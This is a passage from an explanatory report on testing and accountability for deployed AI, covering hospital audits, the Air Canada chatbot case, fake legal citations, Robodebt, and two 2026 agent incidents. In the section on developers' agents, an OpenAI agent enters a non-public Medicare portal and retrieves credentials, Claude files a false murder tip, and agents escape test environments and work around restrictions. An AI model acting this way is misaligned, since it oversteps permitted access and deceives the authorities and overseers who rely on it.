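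A buyer can detect most of these faults from dates and complaints, but the faults reveal little about how often the AI was wrong. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented information. Its list of the records released so far includes none, though CMS is still producing documents. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, but that doesn't prove the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose treatments it thought doctors often overused. Hanson also points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

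Figures from Texas come closer to measuring the AI itself. Healthcare Dive traces them to a *Washington Post* article from March, not to the released records. The AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. As Nonalgorithmic notes, the clinicians therefore reversed more than half of what the AI had not approved (22 of every 38 requests). The company could calculate this only because it kept the AI's first answer as well as the final one. The figures don't show how many of the AI's approvals were wrong, and some of the reversals may also have been mistakes.

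### Checking a system with no fixed outcome

A hospital can look up whether a patient deteriorated, but to judge whether a discharge letter was good or a spinal injection was justified, it needs written criteria and someone qualified to apply them.

CMS uses this method in the pilot. It regularly audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's existing coverage criteria and scores them for accuracy and speed, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, and a company loses its payment if an appeal overturns one. The audit doesn't require access to the model, so it works even for an agent. Genzeon, for example, uses agents to summarise medical records and compare them with clinical guidelines, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*.

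The method is better than the penalties attached to it. EFF found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that carelessly refused 20% more requests and lost the full 10% would still earn 8% more (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), unless appeals overturned enough refusals or CMS removed the company from the pilot.

The hospital could check its discharge letters in much the same way. It would list requirements, for instance that each letter includes every drug on the prescription chart, leaves out any the patient has stopped, and mentions all allergies. Two doctors would then separately check the same random sample of 300 letters against the list. If they often disagree, the requirements are too vague. If they find no serious omissions, the true rate is probably below 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence). At 10,000 letters a year, that could still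 mean up to 100 letters with a serious omission.

The doctors should mark the model's original drafts, because marking letters that a colleague has already corrected would measure the model and the colleague together. The hospital should keep the 300 patient records so that, when the provider replaces the model, staff can generate the letters again and compare them with the earlier ones before anyone uses the new model.

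Agents need a further check, because they can take a harmful step on the way to a correct result. An agent might book the right scan but cancel another patient's appointment to make room. The hospital would have to record every action and compare it with a list of permitted actions, preferably first in a copy of the booking system, which is the equivalent of a silent run. Staff should also run each task several times, because the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested behaved inconsistently.

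It is unclear how many hospitals do any of this. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their record systems in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. ONC's figures on testing cover only predictive models.

### What a small hospital can afford

Nong and colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals skip thorough tests, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Some of these obstacles are smaller than they look. Suppose a hospital with 60 beds admits 3,000 patients a year, and two doctors each mark all 300 letters in the audit. At ten minutes a letter, each doctor would spend 50 hours. That is a lot of time,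 but a hospital of any size could spare it once a year.

The alarm is harder to check. The hospital would need 20 months to collect the 5,000 patients required for a basic estimate of sensitivity, and 16 years to collect the 48,000 required to estimate it for patients on beta blockers. In 16 years, the provider would have replaced the tool many times. More money or better analysts wouldn't help, because the hospital has too few patients.

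The hospital can study each case the tool missed. If 60 patients deteriorate in a year and the tool misses a tenth of them, a doctor could read all six records in a day. Six cases won't establish a pattern, but if three of the patients took beta blockers, the hospital would have good reason to ask the provider about it.

For anything more, small hospitals need to work together. Sixteen of them could collect data on 48,000 patients in a year. They could avoid sharing records by following Wong and colleagues, who analysed each site's data separately and combined only the results. Each hospital would still need its own threshold, as the range from 14 to 37 shows, but it could use the group's finding about beta blockers.

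Record-software companies are well placed to organise these checks, because 80% of hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from them, but they would be assessing their own products. Government could organise the checks instead. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector has asked the federal health department for help with evaluating AI tools. With the American disclosure duty about to end, a small hospital may have neither the provider's figures nor its own. That makes the nurses' routine checks more important, especially for the kinds of patient nobody has tested the tool on.

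## Court cases and incident reports

A deployer that never tested its system, or tested it and missed a weakness, may have to explain itself to a court or an official inquiry. Some of the clearest examples come from outside medicine and involve an airline, law firms, a welfare department and two AI laboratories.

### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction within a week. When the airline refused, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

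In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another.

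Rivers did not need to find that anyone at Air Canada knew about the wrong answer before Moffatt complained, and he made no such finding. The airline could have discovered the error without understanding how the software worked, by asking its chatbot the questions that bereaved customers ask and comparing the answers with its own policy. Air Canada never explained what kind of software it was, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may have been much simpler than a current one.

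Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it gives little idea of how much testing would have been enough, because the airline offered no evidence that it had done any. A hospital whose chatbot gave patients wrong advice about fasting before surgery could expect to answer for that advice, but it might still win if it could show that it had tested the chatbot carefully.

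### Lawyers who filed invented cases

In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had done the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the citations. Schwartz told the court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent a case.

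Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for more than Schwartz's misunderstanding of ChatGPT. After Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, the court ordered copies, and Schwartz and LoDuca filed text that ChatGPT had also written. Castel found that Schwartz had good reason to suspect that some of the cases didn't exist and had deliberately avoided confirming it. Even a defender of the regress argument could blame Schwartz for that. Castel also wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth earlier.

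Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled hoping that the story would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but others have evidently made it since. The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-software vendor Vaquill. The total includes cases in which people represented themselves.

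Federal rules have long required American lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, so ignorance was never a complete defence. Professional bodies and judges have become less tolerant of it. In July 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they need a reasonable understanding of what the particular AI tool they use can and can't do. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over a filing against Walmart in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. He fined the lawyer who drafted it with AI $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing it without checking, although they hadn't used the AI themselves.

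According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote, "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. The fine was also smaller than the one in Mata's case, so penalties haven't necessarily grown.

Some court rules now apply regardless of what a lawyer understood about AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer who has never heard of AI hallucinations can comply by looking up every case. The rule works well for citations because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists in a minute or two. It is harder to apply to a patient deterioration score, because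 a nurse has nowhere to look up the right answer.

A lawyer who looks up a cited case also has to read it. The doctors who used CORA often accepted a wrong answer when a real source seemed to support it, and a lawyer could make the same mistake with a real judgment. Specialist tools don't remove the problem. In a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search real documents before answering. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked 12 unrelated questions would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer (1 − 0.83¹²). Newer versions may hallucinate less often.

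In these cases, judges have mostly blamed the right people. The lawyers chose to rely on the tool or on a colleague's draft, and could check every citation before they signed, so they were not in a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme used only arithmetic, not AI. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. If those figures disagreed with the department's records and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

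Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She earns A$19,500 that year, an average of A$750 over 26 fortnights. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the software applies the A$750 average to each of those 13 fortnights and calculates a debt. The method works only for people with steady incomes, and many people who claim benefits have incomes that vary.

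Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Holmes could compel witnesses and documents, so she could reconstruct who had known what. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging might not be a lawful way to calculate a debt. Early in 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet said it wouldn't. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask the obvious question of why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of the department about the errors she was seeing, but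 the scheme continued for more than two years.

The government bore most of the cost, through refunds and a class action settlement. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

In the earlier example of the data analyst and the ward manager, a hospital failed because the warning never reached the person responsible, but warnings about Robodebt did reach senior people. More documentation or training for front-line staff would have done little good, since a front-line officer had already understood the problem. Holmes's criticism of Morrison also follows the reasonable-expectation view, because she faulted him for failing to ask a question he should have asked.

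### Agents run by their own developers

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer for agents they were running themselves. Each was both developer and deployer, so it knew far more about its system than an ordinary customer could.

OpenAI's agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of the company's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account. OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, and meant it to use published statistics. When the agent had trouble finding them, it got into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. The portal belongs to Services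 Australia, which ran Robodebt under an earlier name.

Anthropic's incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale to the public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had told the model to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

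The dates in the table come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic and the police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | 28 September |
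| Developer told the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days before the developer knew | Up to 54 | 72 |
| Further days before it told the agency | At least 29 | 9 |
| Total | 83 | 81 |

The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Services Australia learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI had sent to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The email also understated the problem. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords.

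No court judged these incidents, but public officials criticised both companies, largely for the delays. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's reaction to the late disclosure, and the Philadelphia police called their own wait "unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and admitted that it should have responded better. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described the real-world impact of its incidents as minimal. That is fair for the Philadelphia tip, which had little impact partly because of the police spam filter.

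Both companies could probably have foreseen this kind of trouble. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The signs appeared weeks before an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so it is unclear whether any came early enough to prevent the Medicare breach. Anthropic needed no such warning, because a model that performs tasks on random live websites will eventually submit a form that someone takes seriously.

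Anthropic attributes most of its incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This description fits the Medicare breach well. It fits the murder tip less well, because anyone could submit the form and Anthropic had told Claude to carry out tasks on the page.

### What the delays mean for customers

Even developers, who have complete records of what their agents did, overlook incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The company missed an incident from January, which it found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The wider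 search found no other cases as serious.

A hospital is in a better position in some ways, because it wouldn't normally run an experimental model without safeguards and its agents do much less. Suppose an agent that books appointments takes 500 actions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. If nobody noticed for 81 days, it would make about 40 mistakes. A clerk who compared each day's log with the list of permitted actions might find most mistakes the morning after they happened.

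But the hospital can't learn from incidents elsewhere until someone discloses them. Anthropic published its report 11 days after discovering the Philadelphia tip, and nearly three months after Claude sent it. Until then, a hospital using the same model had no way of knowing that the model might submit a false statement to the police. The hospital could ask in its contract for prompt notice of such incidents, but the developer can't give notice of something it hasn't found. It would be safer to prevent the agent from submitting forms on any website the hospital hasn't approved.

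Another organisation's agent could also affect a hospital, so the hospital needs an address for security reports and someone to check it every day, including weekends.

### Missing rates and hindsight

All these cases became public because something went wrong and somebody noticed. Moffatt kept a screenshot, but other passengers may have received the same answer and paid the full fare without complaining. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* leaves out most mere allegations and isn't meant to track every fake citation. A fake citation that neither the judge nor the other side looked up won't appear there.

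The database therefore can't show how often lawyers who use AI cite invented cases. If lawyers filed ten times as many AI-assisted briefs this year as two years ago, and the database recorded five times as many cases, an AI-assisted brief would have become half as likely to end up in the database. Judges and opponents may also be checking more carefully, which would raise the count without any change in lawyers' behaviour.

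Comparisons between professions are just as unreliable. A fake citation is easy to prove and appears in a public document. When a tool that predicts patient deterioration misses a patient, the family may never learn that the hospital used it. So the large number of legal cases doesn't mean that lawyers use AI more carelessly than hospitals do.

After an accident, people tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described to participants a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. When participants had to decide in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no clear difference.

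Hindsight may also bias judgements of Air Canada and Anthropic. The airline's website must have covered hundreds of subjects, but Rivers had to consider only the one that had gone wrong, which makes it seem obvious now that someone should have asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The case against the people who ran Robodebt is less open to this objection, because the lawyers gave their warning in 2014, before the scheme had charged anyone. Investigators can judge a deployer more fairly if they have dated records of what it tested, what it found and who received the results.
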